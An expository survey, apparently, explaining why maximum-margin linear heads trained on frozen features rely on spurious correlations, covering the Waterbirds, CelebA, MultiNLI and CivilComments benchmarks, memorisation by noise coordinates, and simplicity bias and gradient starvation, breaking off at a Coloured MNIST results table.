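# Why maximum-margin linear heads on frozen features rely on spurious directions

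## Linear heads, margins and spurious features

A linear head, or linear probe, is a linear classifier trained on top of a pretrained neural network. The network turns each input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into a list of numbers called features. It is called a frozen encoder because its weights stay fixed while the head is trained. The head has one weight per feature and classifies each input by the sign of the weighted sum of its features. Training only the head takes little compute. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026) note in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* that linear heads are widely used in transfer learning, where a network trained for one task supplies the features for another.

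Linear heads often rely on features that merely correlate with the correct label in the training data, even when the encoder's output also contains the features that determine the label. Between 2020 and 2026, researchers proposed several explanations, most of which involve the maximum-margin classifier, the separating boundary farthest from the nearest training point.

### Birds and backgrounds

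Suppose a classifier sorts photographs into waterbirds and landbirds. Ducks mostly appear over water and woodpeckers mostly among trees. The bird's shape is a core feature because it determines the label whatever the background. The background is a spurious feature because it agrees with the label in most of the training photographs but does not determine it (a gull in a forest is still a waterbird).

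*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced Waterbirds, a data set built around this case. Its images show birds cut out of existing photographs and pasted onto backgrounds of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land, and only 56 of the 4,795 images show a waterbird on land. In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds, so that there are enough images of the rare combinations to measure accuracy on them reliably.

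The label y is +1 for waterbirds and −1 for landbirds, and the spurious attribute a is +1 for water and −1 for land. Each of the four pairs (y, a) defines a group. The majority groups are those with a = y, and the minority groups are waterbirds on land and landbirds on water. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy among the four groups. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, report the same quantity as an error rate, the highest of the four. Their Waterbirds experiment also used frozen features. They trained only a logistic regression on random projections of features from a fixed ResNet-18, a standard image network.

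Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), looks for the weights w that make the average loss over all n training examples small:

(1/n) Σ ℓ(yᵢ(w·xᵢ)), with ℓ(m) = log(1 + e^(−m)) for logistic regression.

Every image has equal weight here, so the 56 waterbirds on land make up a little over 1% of the total. A classifier that used only the background would have 95% average accuracy on the training set but zero worst-group accuracy, because it would misclassify every minority image.

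### The maximum-margin problem

The head gives an input with features x the score w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … and answers +1 or −1 according to the sign. A training point is on its correct side when y(w·x) is positive. If some w puts every training point on its correct side, the data are linearly separable, and then infinitely many different directions of w do so. The maximum-margin problem picks out one of them:

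minimise ‖w‖² subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training point i.

Here ‖w‖ = √(w₁² + w₂² + …) is the norm, or length, of the weight vector. The problem is called the hard-margin support vector machine.

Minimizing ‖w‖ while requiring every training point to score at least 1 on its correct side maximizes the distance from the boundary to the nearest training point. The boundary consists of the points where w·x = 0, and any other point x lies |w·x|/‖w‖ away from it. Multiplying w by ten multiplies both the score and the norm by ten and leaves the boundary where it was, so a score alone does not determine a distance. The constraint fixes the scale, because at the minimum at least one training point scores exactly 1 on its correct side. Otherwise we could shrink w and still satisfy every constraint. That point is the nearest one, and its distance from the boundary is 1/‖w‖.

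A two-point dataset shows why a maximum-margin head uses both coordinates. Let (3, 4) have label +1 and (−3, −4) have label −1. Both points give the same constraint, 3w₁ + 4w₂ ≥ 1. Since (3, 4) has length 5, a weight vector w can give it a score of at most 5‖w‖, and reaches that only by pointing in the same direction. A score of 1 therefore requires a norm of at least 0.2. The vector w = (3, 4)/25 = (0.12, 0.16) has this norm and gives a score of 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, so each point is 1/0.2 = 5 from the decision boundary. Separating vectors in other directions give smaller distances. The distance is 3 for (1/3, 0), which uses only the first coordinate, and 4 for (0, 1/4), which uses only the second.

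If the first coordinate represents the bird's shape and the second the background, shape alone separates the two points without error. The maximum-margin head still puts a weight of 0.16 on the background and 0.12 on the shape, because any coordinate that agrees with the labels adds distance between the points, and the one with larger values adds more. The background always agrees with the label in this data set. Adding a minority point (3, −4) with label +1 and its mirror image (−3, 4) with label −1 would reduce the background weight to zero.

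### How logistic regression arrives there

People usually fit linear heads with logistic regression. Its loss has no margin constraint, but on separable data the weight vector w still converges in direction to the maximum-margin solution. Once w classifies every point correctly, scaling it up always lowers the loss, which never reaches zero. The loss therefore has no finite optimum, and w grows without limit.

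One route adds a penalty λ‖w‖² to the loss and lets λ shrink towards zero. In 2003 Rosset, Zhu and Hastie proved in *Margin Maximizing Loss Functions* that the direction of the solution then converges to the maximum-margin direction. For the pair of points above, the length-1 weight vector (0.6, 0.8) gives both points a score of 5 on the correct side, while (1, 0) gives them 3. For large scores the logistic loss is close to e^(−score), so if both vectors are scaled up by a factor t, their losses are roughly 2e^(−5t) and 2e^(−3t). The second is about 7 times the first at t = 1 and about 22,000 times at t = 5. With n points, the total loss of the larger-margin direction is at most n times the loss on its nearest point, and at a large enough scale the ratio between the two exponentials exceeds any fixed n. Shrinking the penalty lets the scale grow, so the solution approaches the direction with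 the largest worst-case margin.

The proof needs a loss that falls off fast enough, such as the exponential loss behind boosting (a method that combines many weak classifiers) or the hinge loss of support vector machines. Polynomial losses fall off too slowly. Linear discriminant analysis, another common way to fit a linear classifier, does not necessarily reach the maximum margin. Rosset and colleagues left open whether the maximum-margin separator predicts well, and thought statistical intuition favoured keeping some penalty.

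The other route uses no penalty at all, only patience. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, studied plain gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. They showed that after t steps

w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t),

where ŵ is the solution of the maximum-margin problem and the remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost all data sets. The first term grows and the second does not, so the direction of w(t) tends to that of ŵ. The mechanism is simple enough. Each training point pushes on the weights with a force of about e^(−score), and as the weights grow, the points with the smallest scores come to dominate the sum. The weights turn into a positive combination of these nearest points, the support vectors, and the conditions that characterise the maximum-margin solution describe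 such a combination. The theorem holds from any starting point provided the steps are small enough, and *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression* (2023) extends the result to any constant step size.

Several conditions limit how far this carries over to practice. Soudry and colleagues note that adaptive optimisers such as Adam change the solution that training converges to. The intercept (constant term) that most heads include also matters. When the intercept is added as an extra feature that always equals 1, gradient descent minimises ‖w‖² + b², whereas the standard problem minimises ‖w‖² alone, so the boundary can differ. A penalty that stays above zero, as it often does in practice, also generally gives a different classifier.

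The main limit is that training approaches the maximum-margin direction slowly. The loss falls like 1/t, but the distance to that direction falls only like 1/log t, so going from a thousand steps to a million halves it. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, found that heads on real encoders had still not converged after ten times the usual number of steps. For such heads, the maximum margin describes the direction training approaches, and one should test its predictions before assuming that training has reached it.

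### When the data cannot be separated

All of this assumed separable data, but whether a real head's data are separable depends largely on the numbers of features and examples. If the feature vectors of the training examples are linearly independent, w·xᵢ = yᵢ has an exact solution for any labels, so the data are separable. Linear independence requires at least as many features as examples, and a head with that many features is overparameterised. Rosset and colleagues considered separability a mild assumption for very high-dimensional features. But a ResNet-50, a common image encoder, gives its final layer 2,048 features per image, and training sets can run to hundreds of thousands of images, so the data may or may not be separable.

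Ji and Telgarsky (2018), in *Risk and parameter convergence of logistic regression*, worked out what gradient descent does in general. If every direction misclassifies some point, scaling the weights up raises the loss on that point without bound, so the total loss has a single finite minimum and gradient descent converges to it. This minimum depends on the number of examples in each group. For example, if a head's only feature is the background, coded +1 or −1, and the background agrees with the label in 95% of the examples, the loss is smallest where e^w/(1 + e^w) = 0.95, which gives w = ln 19, or about 2.94. If the background agreed with the label in only half the examples, the best weight would be zero. On separable data, the limiting direction doesn't depend on these counts, because extra copies of a training point only repeat the same constraint.

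Some data sets fall between these two cases. Ji and Telgarsky show that any data set splits uniquely into a part that some direction can separate and a remainder whose points conflict, such as two identical comments with opposite labels. The weights still grow without bound along the maximum-margin direction of the separable part, chosen among directions that give the conflicting points a score of zero. They also include a finite offset that fits the remainder as well as possible. The direction again converges only logarithmically. A few contradictory labels therefore do not remove the pull towards a large margin, but heavy overlap does.

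### The four benchmarks

Most of the evidence on real encoders comes from four data sets, two of images and two of text.

- **Waterbirds** is the data set of pasted birds described above. Hill and colleagues point out that it contains some wrong labels, which most studies, including their own, leave uncorrected.
- **CelebA** consists of photographs of celebrities' faces. The label is whether the hair is blond and the spurious attribute is gender; the smallest group, blond men, has 1,387 training images.
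- **MultiNLI** consists of pairs of sentences, and the classifier has to say whether the first entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither. The spurious attribute is a negation word (*nobody*, *no*, *never* or *nothing*) in the second sentence, which often accompanies contradiction. Three labels and two attribute values make six groups, the smallest being entailment with negation, at 1,521 examples.
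- **CivilComments** consists of online comments with the label toxic or not toxic, and the spurious attribute is whether a comment mentions a demographic identity. The version in *WILDS* (2020), a collection of data sets in which training and test conditions differ, has eight identities and sixteen overlapping groups. Other studies merge the identities into a single attribute and so have four groups, and worst-group figures from the two versions are not comparable.

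With three labels, as in MultiNLI, the head has one weight vector per class, and the margin is the smallest amount by which the correct class's score exceeds any other class's. Rosset and colleagues extended their theorem to this case.

Test accuracy after ordinary ERM training, in per cent:

| Benchmark | Training examples | Average | Worst group | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 4,795 | 97.3 | 60.0 | Sagawa and colleagues, 2019 |
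| CelebA | 162,770 | 94.8 | 41.1 | Sagawa and colleagues, 2019 |
| MultiNLI | 206,175 | 82.5 | 65.7 | Sagawa and colleagues, 2019 |
| CivilComments (16 groups) | 269,038 | 92.2 | 56.0 | *WILDS* |

In the first three rows, the networks correctly classified at least 99.9% of the training examples even in their worst group, so the minority errors appear almost entirely on new examples.

These results come from networks whose weights were all trained, so they don't by themselves show whether the encoder failed to represent the core feature or the final layer failed to use it. Researchers can separate the two by last-layer retraining, which freezes the trained network and refits only its final linear layer on held-out data. As Hill and colleagues explain, the method can succeed only if ordinary training has already learned both core and spurious features and the last layer relies too heavily on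 the spurious ones. It succeeds in many cases, at least when groups are better balanced in the held-out data than in the training set. If the encoder's output contains the core feature, and that feature is sufficient to determine the label, why does the head not use it alone?

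## 2020: Why extra dimensions favour the spurious feature

Extra dimensions may favour the spurious feature because they let a head fit the minority examples through noise. A head that relies on the background gets these examples wrong. With few features, it can correct this only by giving more weight to the core feature. With many, it can instead fit each minority example through that example's own noise, and so reach zero training error without the core feature. Sagawa and colleagues developed this explanation in 2020. They measured how minority error changes as a classifier grows, then proved the effect in a linear model they built.

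### Minority error as models grow

For Waterbirds they kept the ResNet-18 fixed and changed only the size of the head. They multiplied each image's feature vector by a random matrix with m rows, set negative results to zero, and fitted a logistic regression on the resulting m numbers, with a weight penalty too small to matter. They varied m from 1 to 10,000, which is about twice the number of training images.

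In the main experiments, Sagawa and colleagues used reweighting instead of plain ERM. They divided each example's loss by its group's share of the training set, so the 56 waterbirds on land counted as much in total as all the landbirds on land.

The best head had 90 random features and misclassified 17.7% of the training images and 26.6% of the test images in its worst group. Heads large enough to fit every training image did better than small heads on average, but their worst-group test error was at least 42.4%.

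On CelebA they trained every layer of a ResNet-10 and varied its width from 1 to 96. The narrowest network had a worst-group error of 12.4% on the training set and 25.6% on the test set. Wider networks fitted the training set perfectly, and their worst-group test error rose above 60%.

The group that fared worst on each data set was the smallest one, blond men in CelebA and waterbirds on land in Waterbirds. The large models classified all of these examples correctly in training, so they must have fitted many of them through patterns that don't carry over to new images. The small models' results show that a pattern that worked for every group was available. A large model could have used that pattern too, and memorised only the examples that the pattern gets wrong.

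Under plain ERM, without reweighting, worst-group error stayed above 50% on CelebA and near 44% on Waterbirds for small and large models alike. So the experiments show that extra capacity takes away the benefit of reweighting, not that it harms minority groups in general. A strong penalty on the weights restores part of the benefit. Among heads with 10,000 random features, the best reweighted ones were penalised so strongly that they no longer fitted every training example. On CelebA, though, a narrow network still beat the wide ones under a strong penalty.

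### Majority share and relative noise

Sagawa and colleagues used synthetic data because real images differ in too many ways to show which property of the data matters. Each of 3,000 training points had 100 core coordinates, centred on the label y with noise variance 100, and 100 spurious coordinates, centred on the spurious attribute a with noise variance 1. Averaging 100 coordinates divides the noise variance by 100, so the core average equals y plus noise of variance 1, and the spurious average equals a plus noise of variance 0.01. The attribute agreed with the label in 90% of the training points.

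They fitted reweighted heads on random features of these points, as they had for Waterbirds, and saw the same pattern. The lowest worst-group error, 28.5%, came from a head too small to fit the training set, while large heads levelled off at about 55%. When they replaced the spurious signal with noise centred on zero, the largest heads performed best.

How much extra features raised worst-group error depended on the majority share and on how noisy the core coordinates were relative to the spurious ones. With equal groups, extra features lowered the error, but they raised it more as the majority share grew. Small heads beat large ones only when the core coordinates were at least as noisy as the spurious ones.

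Both findings fit a simple account. A head that relies on the spurious feature has to memorise the minority points, while one that relies on the core feature has to memorise every point, in any group, whose core value is misleading. If the minority is small and the core feature is noisy, the first head has fewer points to memorise.

### The model with noise coordinates

To turn this account into a proof, Sagawa and colleagues reduced the core and spurious features to one coordinate each and added N coordinates of pure noise:

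- x_core = y + noise of variance σ²_core,
- x_spu = a + noise of variance σ²_spu,
- x_noise = N independent normal values, each with mean 0 and variance σ²_noise/N.

Dividing by N keeps the squared length of the noise vector close to σ²_noise for any number of coordinates. As N grows, each example's noise vector becomes nearly perpendicular to all the others. The inner product of two such vectors is typically about σ²_noise/√N, or about 1% of their squared length when N = 10,000.

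The minimum-norm head builds its noise weights from the training examples themselves:

w_noise = Σ αᵢ x_noise,ᵢ.

The term for example i adds about αᵢσ²_noise to that example's own score and almost nothing to any other training or test point. A large αᵢ means that the head has memorised example i. (Formally, Sagawa and colleagues count an example as memorised if |αᵢ| is at least γ²/σ²_noise, for a constant γ that they choose in the proof.)

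Memorisation adds to the norm. Raising one example's score by h requires |αᵢ| = h/σ²_noise, which adds αᵢ²σ²_noise = h²/σ²_noise to ‖w‖². If σ²_noise = 1, raising a score by 1 adds 1 to ‖w‖², and raising it by 2 adds 4. Because the maximum-margin head minimises the norm, it keeps the total of these increases as low as the data allow.

### Two ways to separate the data

A head can separate the training points without any weight on the core coordinate. Proposition 1 bounds the cost of doing so by an explicit construction. The spurious noise is so small that every training point's spurious coordinate lies within 0.2 of a. A spurious weight of 1.3125 therefore gives each majority point a score of at least 0.8 × 1.3125 = 1.05, which is enough without memorisation. It pushes each minority point to −1.575 at worst, and a memorisation term of 2.61 lifts that point back above 1. The squared norm comes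 to about

1.72 + 6.8 n_min/σ²_noise,

which grows only with the number of minority points, n_min.

Proposition 2 covers heads with no weight on the spurious coordinate. If σ²_core = 1, the core coordinate has the wrong sign for about 16% of points in every group, and no positive weight on it can raise their scores to 1. The head has to memorise at least a fixed fraction of the training set, so its squared norm is at least a constant times n/σ²_noise, where n is the number of training points. When the minority is small enough, the head that ignores the core feature has the smaller norm.

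The propositions don't specify how small the minority must be, but a simplified calculation gives a rough answer. Suppose the noise vectors are exactly orthogonal, the spurious coordinate equals a with no noise, and σ²_core = 1. The weights on the core and spurious coordinates add only a fixed amount to the squared norm, which we can neglect when there are many points. The rest of the squared norm is n/σ²_noise times the average squared shortfall, where a point's shortfall is the amount by which its score falls below 1 before memorisation.

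With weight u on the spurious coordinate alone, majority points fall short by 1 − u and minority points by 1 + u. If p is the majority share, the average squared shortfall is

p(1 − u)² + (1 − p)(1 + u)².

This is smallest at u = 2p − 1, where it equals 4p(1 − p).

With weight v on the core coordinate alone, a point's score is v(1 + z), where z is standard normal noise. A larger v brings more of the correctly signed points up to 1 but pushes the wrongly signed ones further below it. Regardless of the group sizes, the average squared shortfall below 1 is smallest at v ≈ 0.68, where it is about 0.46.

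| Majority share p | Spurious feature only, 4p(1 − p) | Core feature only |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.46 |
| 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| 0.87 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| 0.95 | 0.19 | 0.46 |

Once the majority share passes about 0.87, relying on the spurious feature requires a smaller weight norm than relying on the core feature. At 0.95, the share in Waterbirds, it requires less than half the norm.

The maximum-margin head can combine both coordinates. At p = 0.95 the combination with the smallest norm penalty, 0.14 per point, has a weight of about 0.47 on the core coordinate and 0.84 on the spurious one. On a new minority point the spurious coordinate favours the wrong class, so the score has the correct sign only if 0.47(1 + z) exceeds 0.84. The head is therefore wrong about 78% of the time, whereas a head that used only the core feature would be wrong 16% of the time. The two weights are equal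 at a majority share of about 0.87, where the head misclassifies half of new minority points.

### Theorem 1 and its limits

Theorem 1 makes the comparison for all separating heads at once, including those that mix the two features. It assumes that

- the majority outnumbers the minority by at least 2,000 to 1,
- the minority has at least 100 points,
- σ²_core is at least 1,
- σ²_spu is at most 1/(16 log(100 n_maj)), where n_maj is the number of majority points, and
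- σ²_noise is at most n_maj/600².

If N is large enough, the maximum-margin head has a worst-group error of at least 2/3, with high probability over the draw of the training data.

The proof uses the norm from Proposition 1 to show that the squared norm of the maximum-margin head is at most about 6.8 n_min/σ²_noise, plus a term too small to matter here. Each majority point the head memorises (with γ² = 0.9) adds at least 0.81/σ²_noise to the squared norm, so the head can memorise at most 6.8/0.81, or about 8.4, majority points for each minority point. With 2,000 majority points per minority point, that is about 0.4% of the majority.

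Almost every majority point must then get a positive score from the core and spurious coordinates alone. These scores follow a normal distribution with mean w_core + w_spu and standard deviation D. If fewer than 0.6% of them may be negative, the mean must be at least 2.51 D. For minority points the spurious term changes sign, so their mean score is w_core − w_spu. Since D is at least w_core when σ²_core ≥ 1, that mean is at most −0.51 D. At least about 70% of minority scores are therefore negative, and the approximations in the proof lower the guarantee to 2/3.

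Without noise coordinates, worst-group error is much lower, at least with reweighting. Sagawa and colleagues set N = 0, σ²_core = 1 and σ²_spu = 0, kept the group ratio at 2,000 to 1, and let both groups grow without limit. Reweighted logistic regression then converges to a weight of 2 on the core coordinate and 0 on the spurious one. The theorem bounds its worst-group error below 1/4, and the limiting weights give an error of about 16%.

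The contrast depends on reweighting. Plain ERM on the same two coordinates converges to the log-odds of the label, with a weight of 2 on the core coordinate and ln 2,000 ≈ 7.6 on the spurious one. By that arithmetic, it misclassifies more than 99% of minority points even without noise coordinates. The noise coordinates matter for reweighted training because they can make the data separable, and on separable data reweighted training leads to the same maximum-margin head as ERM.

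The theorem's conditions are far from those of any benchmark. The first two imply at least 200,000 majority points, and no benchmark comes near the required majority-to-minority ratio of 2,000 to 1; in Waterbirds it is 19 to 1. The proof also requires the inner product of any two noise vectors to be below σ²_noise/n⁶. Typical inner products are about σ²_noise/√N, so N must be of the order of n¹², far more dimensions than any encoder could have. These numbers look like by-products of the proof technique. In simulations with a majority share and noise levels much closer to ordinary ones, Sagawa and colleagues found that large linear heads in this model behaved much like large random-feature heads on their synthetic data.

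The assumption of orthogonal noise is a more serious problem for real heads. A space of 2,048 dimensions holds at most 2,048 mutually orthogonal vectors, so the 4,795 Waterbirds images cannot all have orthogonal noise vectors in the feature space of a ResNet-50. When noise vectors overlap, memorising one example changes the scores of others, and the accounting above no longer applies exactly. The variation in real features is also unlikely to be pure noise, because much of it reflects image content.

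Sagawa and colleagues noted another limit of their model, which supposes that heads use the spurious feature because it is less noisy than the core feature. A core feature could instead be accurate but need weights of large norm, which the maximum-margin objective would penalise. In the accounting above, a core feature without noise needs no memorisation, so with enough examples the core-only head always has the smaller norm.

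### Do larger models still do worse?

The 2020 result raised the worry that accuracy on minority groups would keep falling as models grew. In *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) tested this for plain ERM, the usual choice when the groups are unlabelled. They varied the depth and width of standard image and text networks (ResNet, VGG, MobileNet and BERT), started some from pretrained weights and others from random ones, and trained them to convergence on Waterbirds, MultiNLI and two CelebA tasks.

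Larger models did no worse on the worst group in any of these settings. Among pretrained networks, larger ones did better on Waterbirds and MultiNLI and about the same on CelebA. On Waterbirds, going from a pretrained ResNet-18 to a ResNet-152 lowered worst-group error by about 18%. For networks trained from scratch, greater size neither helped nor hurt.

Pham and colleagues also repeated the random-feature experiment with ERM. Worst-group error on Waterbirds fell as they added features, then stayed around 50% beyond about 1,000 features. This agrees with the ERM results from 2020, which were poor at every size. The two papers conflict less than they appear to from their headlines, because in 2020 increasing size did harm only in the reweighted experiments.

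The random-feature experiments test the memorisation account more directly than the gains from larger pretrained networks do, because the encoder stays the same and only the head grows. A ResNet-152 differs from a ResNet-18 in what its features represent as well as in parameter count. If its features carry a cleaner core signal, the memorisation account predicts less reliance on the background, because fewer points need memorising.

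*How does overparametrization affect performance on minority groups?* (2022) analyses a two-group regression model with adjustable signal strength, group sizes, noise and difference between the groups. In that model, overparameterisation generally improves minority performance or leaves it stable. Whether extra dimensions hurt therefore depends on the data and the training objective, and Theorem 1 describes one combination in which they do.

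### Memorisation after 2020

Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, returned to the model with noise coordinates to study a core feature that predicts the label perfectly. In their example, the spurious feature agrees with the label in 90% of training points and its coordinate is five times as large as the core feature's, so gradient descent learns the spurious feature faster. They trained with ERM in both of their cases.

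Without noise coordinates, the classifier first learned the spurious feature and fitted the majority. The minority points then dominated the remaining loss, which the classifier could reduce only by shifting weight to the core feature. It became accurate on every group. With noise coordinates, training began in the same way, but the classifier then fitted the minority points through their noise. The loss reached zero with little weight on the core feature, and the classifier misclassified new minority points. Adding another spurious feature gave the same result.

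A weight of 1 on the core coordinate separates all the data with a squared norm of 1 and no memorisation. Relying on the spurious coordinate requires memorisation, which adds to the squared norm in proportion to n but adds less when the noise vectors are longer. By the arithmetic of the previous sections, with a majority share of 0.9 and a spurious coordinate five times as large, the spurious feature should contribute more to the maximum-margin score than the core feature only if the squared length of the noise vectors exceeds about 0.47n. If the noise has variance 1 in each coordinate, this requires at least 47 noise coordinates for every 100 examples.

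Bayat and colleagues state a theorem with a weaker requirement. They conclude that an ERM classifier with a vanishing weight penalty comes to predict the spurious attribute on every new point if the spurious coordinate is large enough and the number of noise coordinates d is much larger than log n. That condition on d looks too weak. If d is much larger than log n but much smaller than n, a linear head cannot memorise a fixed fraction of n examples, while a large weight on the core coordinate alone would drive the training loss towards zero. The conclusion is plausible when d is comparable to n or larger, the overparameterised case.

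They also looked for signs of memorisation in real networks. The self-influence of a training example is how much the model's probability for its correct label drops when the example is left out of training. Retraining once per example would take too much computation, so they used an approximation called TRAK. In a network trained with ERM on Waterbirds, minority examples had higher self-influence than majority examples, as the memorisation account predicts. This evidence is suggestive at best, because removing one of 56 waterbirds on land could change the model more than removing one of thousands of landbirds on land, whichever features the model uses. It also comes from networks trained in full, so we can learn little from it about heads on frozen features.

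Bayat and colleagues showed that memorisation is not always harmful, using a regression task with noisy targets. They added noise coordinates of different sizes and trained until the loss was almost zero. With very small noise coordinates, the model learned the true curve and used the coordinates only to fit the errors in the targets, so its predictions on new points stayed accurate. With noise coordinates ten times larger, it fitted the targets mostly through them and only partly learned the curve. With no noise coordinates, it had to fit a curve through every noisy target, and its predictions on new points were poor.

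Their proposed remedy, memorisation-aware training, first trains two auxiliary networks, each on half of the data. Each network then predicts label probabilities for the other half, whose labels it cannot have memorised. The main network trains with the logarithms of these held-out probabilities added to its class scores. An example contributes little to the loss if the auxiliary network already predicts it correctly, and more if it does not. This directs training towards the minority examples without requiring group labels in the training data.

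The table gives the worst-group test accuracy, in per cent, that Bayat and colleagues report. They used group labels in the validation set to choose settings for all three methods. Group DRO, which minimises the loss on the worst group, also needs group labels in the training set.

| Benchmark | ERM | Memorisation-aware training | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6 | 88.1 | 86.5 |
| CelebA | 47.2 | 90.5 | 88.3 |
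| MultiNLI | 67.9 | 74.6 | 73.4 |
| CivilComments | 69.5 | 74.0 | 73.8 |

Self-influence on Waterbirds also fell and became similar across groups. These gains don't show that memorisation caused the original failure, because the method could also help by moving the boundary towards the majority. Adding held-out scores to the loss requires larger margins from examples that the auxiliary networks misclassify, and in a small logistic regression experiment Bayat and colleagues found that such a shift changes the classifier that training converges to.

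## 2020–2021: Simplicity bias in the networks that supply the features

The memorisation model leaves out core features that are accurate but need weights of large norm. Whether a core feature needs such weights depends on how the encoder learned its features. Networks trained by gradient descent tend to learn features that are easier to fit and neglect harder ones, which is called simplicity bias. If the spurious feature is the easier one, the encoder may represent the core feature only weakly, or not at all.

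### One simple feature and many complex ones

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) uses data sets in which every feature predicts the label on its own, but some features need a more complicated boundary than others. The paper measures a feature's simplicity by the smallest number of linear pieces in a boundary that classifies as well as the feature allows. A linear coordinate, with positive examples between 0.1 and 1 and negative ones between −1 and −0.1, needs one piece. In a k-slab coordinate, the two classes alternate over k intervals, so the boundary needs k − 1 pieces. For example, a 3-slab coordinate has one class in the middle and the other at both ends, so it needs two.

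The main data set had 50 coordinates, one linear and 49 with five slabs. A second had one coordinate with five slabs and 49 with seven. A third, MNIST-CIFAR, joined a handwritten digit to a small photograph. One class paired 0s with cars and the other paired 1s with trucks, so either half of the image was enough to determine the label.

To measure how much a network relied on a feature, they replaced that feature's values with values drawn at random from the whole data set. This breaks the feature's link to the label and leaves the other features unchanged. They then recomputed the accuracy and the AUC, which measures how well the scores rank positive examples above negative ones (1.0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance).

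On all three data sets, randomising the simple feature lowered the AUC to about 0.5. Randomising all the complex features at once left it at 1.0 and hardly changed the networks' scores. The result held for fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks on the synthetic data and for four standard image networks on MNIST-CIFAR. Even when the data had 249 complex features and only one simple one, a wide network used only the simple one. The complex features could be learned, since networks trained on the same number of examples without the simple coordinate used the slabs and reached 100% accuracy. One of the image networks classified the photographs alone with 95.4% accuracy.

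The preference persisted when the simple feature was less reliable. Shah and colleagues added noise to the linear coordinate so that it could give at most 95% accuracy, and combined it with 7-slab coordinates that predicted the label perfectly. The networks reached about 95% test accuracy, which fell to chance when the linear coordinate was randomised. Their training accuracy was between 98% and 99.9%, so they had also fitted most of the training points that the linear coordinate gets wrong. They appear to have memorised these points, because the fit did not carry over to new data.

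Shah and colleagues also proved a version of the result for networks with one hidden layer. In their data, one coordinate was linear, one was 3-slab and the rest were noise. After training, the weights on the linear coordinate were roughly √d times as large as those on the slab coordinate, where d is the number of coordinates, and the slab weights had barely moved from their random starting values. A large-margin network would use the linear and slab coordinates equally, so simplicity bias reduces the network's margin in input space. A linear head, by contrast, maximises the margin in the space of the encoder's features.

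The randomisation test is limited for frozen encoders because it only shows which features the network's output depends on. A network may compute a feature in its hidden layers but give it almost no weight in its output.

### Reading features out of hidden layers

In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) trained standard image networks on synthetic images that combined ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours. They then froze the networks and fitted linear probes to read each attribute from the upper layers.

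In untrained networks colour was the easiest attribute for a probe to read, followed by shape and then texture. Training preserved this order. When colour and shape both predicted the label perfectly, the probe could read colour almost without error but was considerably less accurate on shape. In some layers shape was harder to read than before training.

A second experiment tested whether a network would prefer an easy feature to a more reliable hard one. Half of the 32 binary inputs carried the easy feature, which a single linear layer can extract, and the other half carried a hard one based on exclusive-or (true when exactly one of two inputs is true). The hard feature agreed with the label in 90% of examples, but a five-layer network preferred the easy feature even when it agreed in only 80%. Probes could reliably recover the hard feature only when the network was using it, and non-linear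 probes did little better than linear ones. This is the clearest evidence from 2020 that training can leave a predictive feature out of the representation, though the network was small and trained on only 256 examples.

### Gradient starvation

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term gradient starvation for cases where frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki and colleagues (2020) developed the idea into a general explanation of why networks neglect predictive features.

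Under the logistic loss, the factor that scales an example's gradient shrinks as the example's score rises, from 0.5 at a score of 0 to about 0.007 at a score of 5. A feature that is easy to fit raises the scores of all the examples that contain it, so the network has to learn any other feature in those examples from the smaller gradients that remain.

Suppose every example is y(5, 1), so that both features predict the label and the first is five times as large. Small gradient steps from zero change the two weights in proportion to 5 and 1. After ten units of training time (step size times number of steps), the score is about 5.5 and the weight on the second feature is 0.21. Without the first feature, that weight would have reached 2.2 in the same time, and its gradient magnitude would still be about 0.10 instead of 0.004.

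In this linear case the weights keep the ratio 5:1, which is also the maximum-margin direction. A deep network must also build the second feature in its hidden layers, using the same shrinking gradient. If the gradient shrinks early enough, the feature may never form.

Pezeshki and colleagues proved their result for very wide networks, whose output is nearly linear in their parameters. They defined the features as the principal directions of that linear model. Each feature has a strength s and a response z, which measures how much the trained network's scores rely on it. When the weights are penalized and two features occur in the same examples, increasing the strength of the stronger feature lowers the final response to the weaker one.

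They illustrated this with two classes of points arranged in interlocking crescents. A network with 500 hidden units learned a curved boundary. When the classes were shifted slightly so that a straight line could separate them, with a gap of only 0.1, the same network learned a nearly straight boundary that ran close to the points. Weight penalties, dropout (switching off random units during training) and a different optimiser did not restore the curved boundary.

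### A penalty on the outputs

Their remedy, spectral decoupling, replaces the usual penalty on the weights with one on the network's outputs ŷ:

Σ log(1 + e^(−yᵢŷᵢ)) + (λ/2) Σ ŷᵢ².

The squared norm of the weights is the sum of (z/s)² over the features, where z is the response through a feature and s is the feature's strength. A response of 1 therefore adds 1 to the penalty if the feature has strength 1, but only 0.04 if it has strength 5, which favours strong features. The sum of squared outputs is the sum of z², so a response of 1 adds the same amount through any feature. Penalising squared outputs also gives each example a finite best score, about 3.4 when λ = 0.01. Above that score, more confidence from a feature already learned raises the loss.

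The penalty was tested on Coloured MNIST, where the task is to tell digits 0–4 from 5–9. Colour agreed with the label in 80% or 90% of the training images, depending on the subset, and in 10% of the test images. A quarter of the labels were wrong, so the best achievable accuracy was 75%.

| Method | Test accuracy, % |
|---|---|
| ERM | 23.7 |
| Output penalty | 68.4 |
| ERM on grey images | 73.0 |

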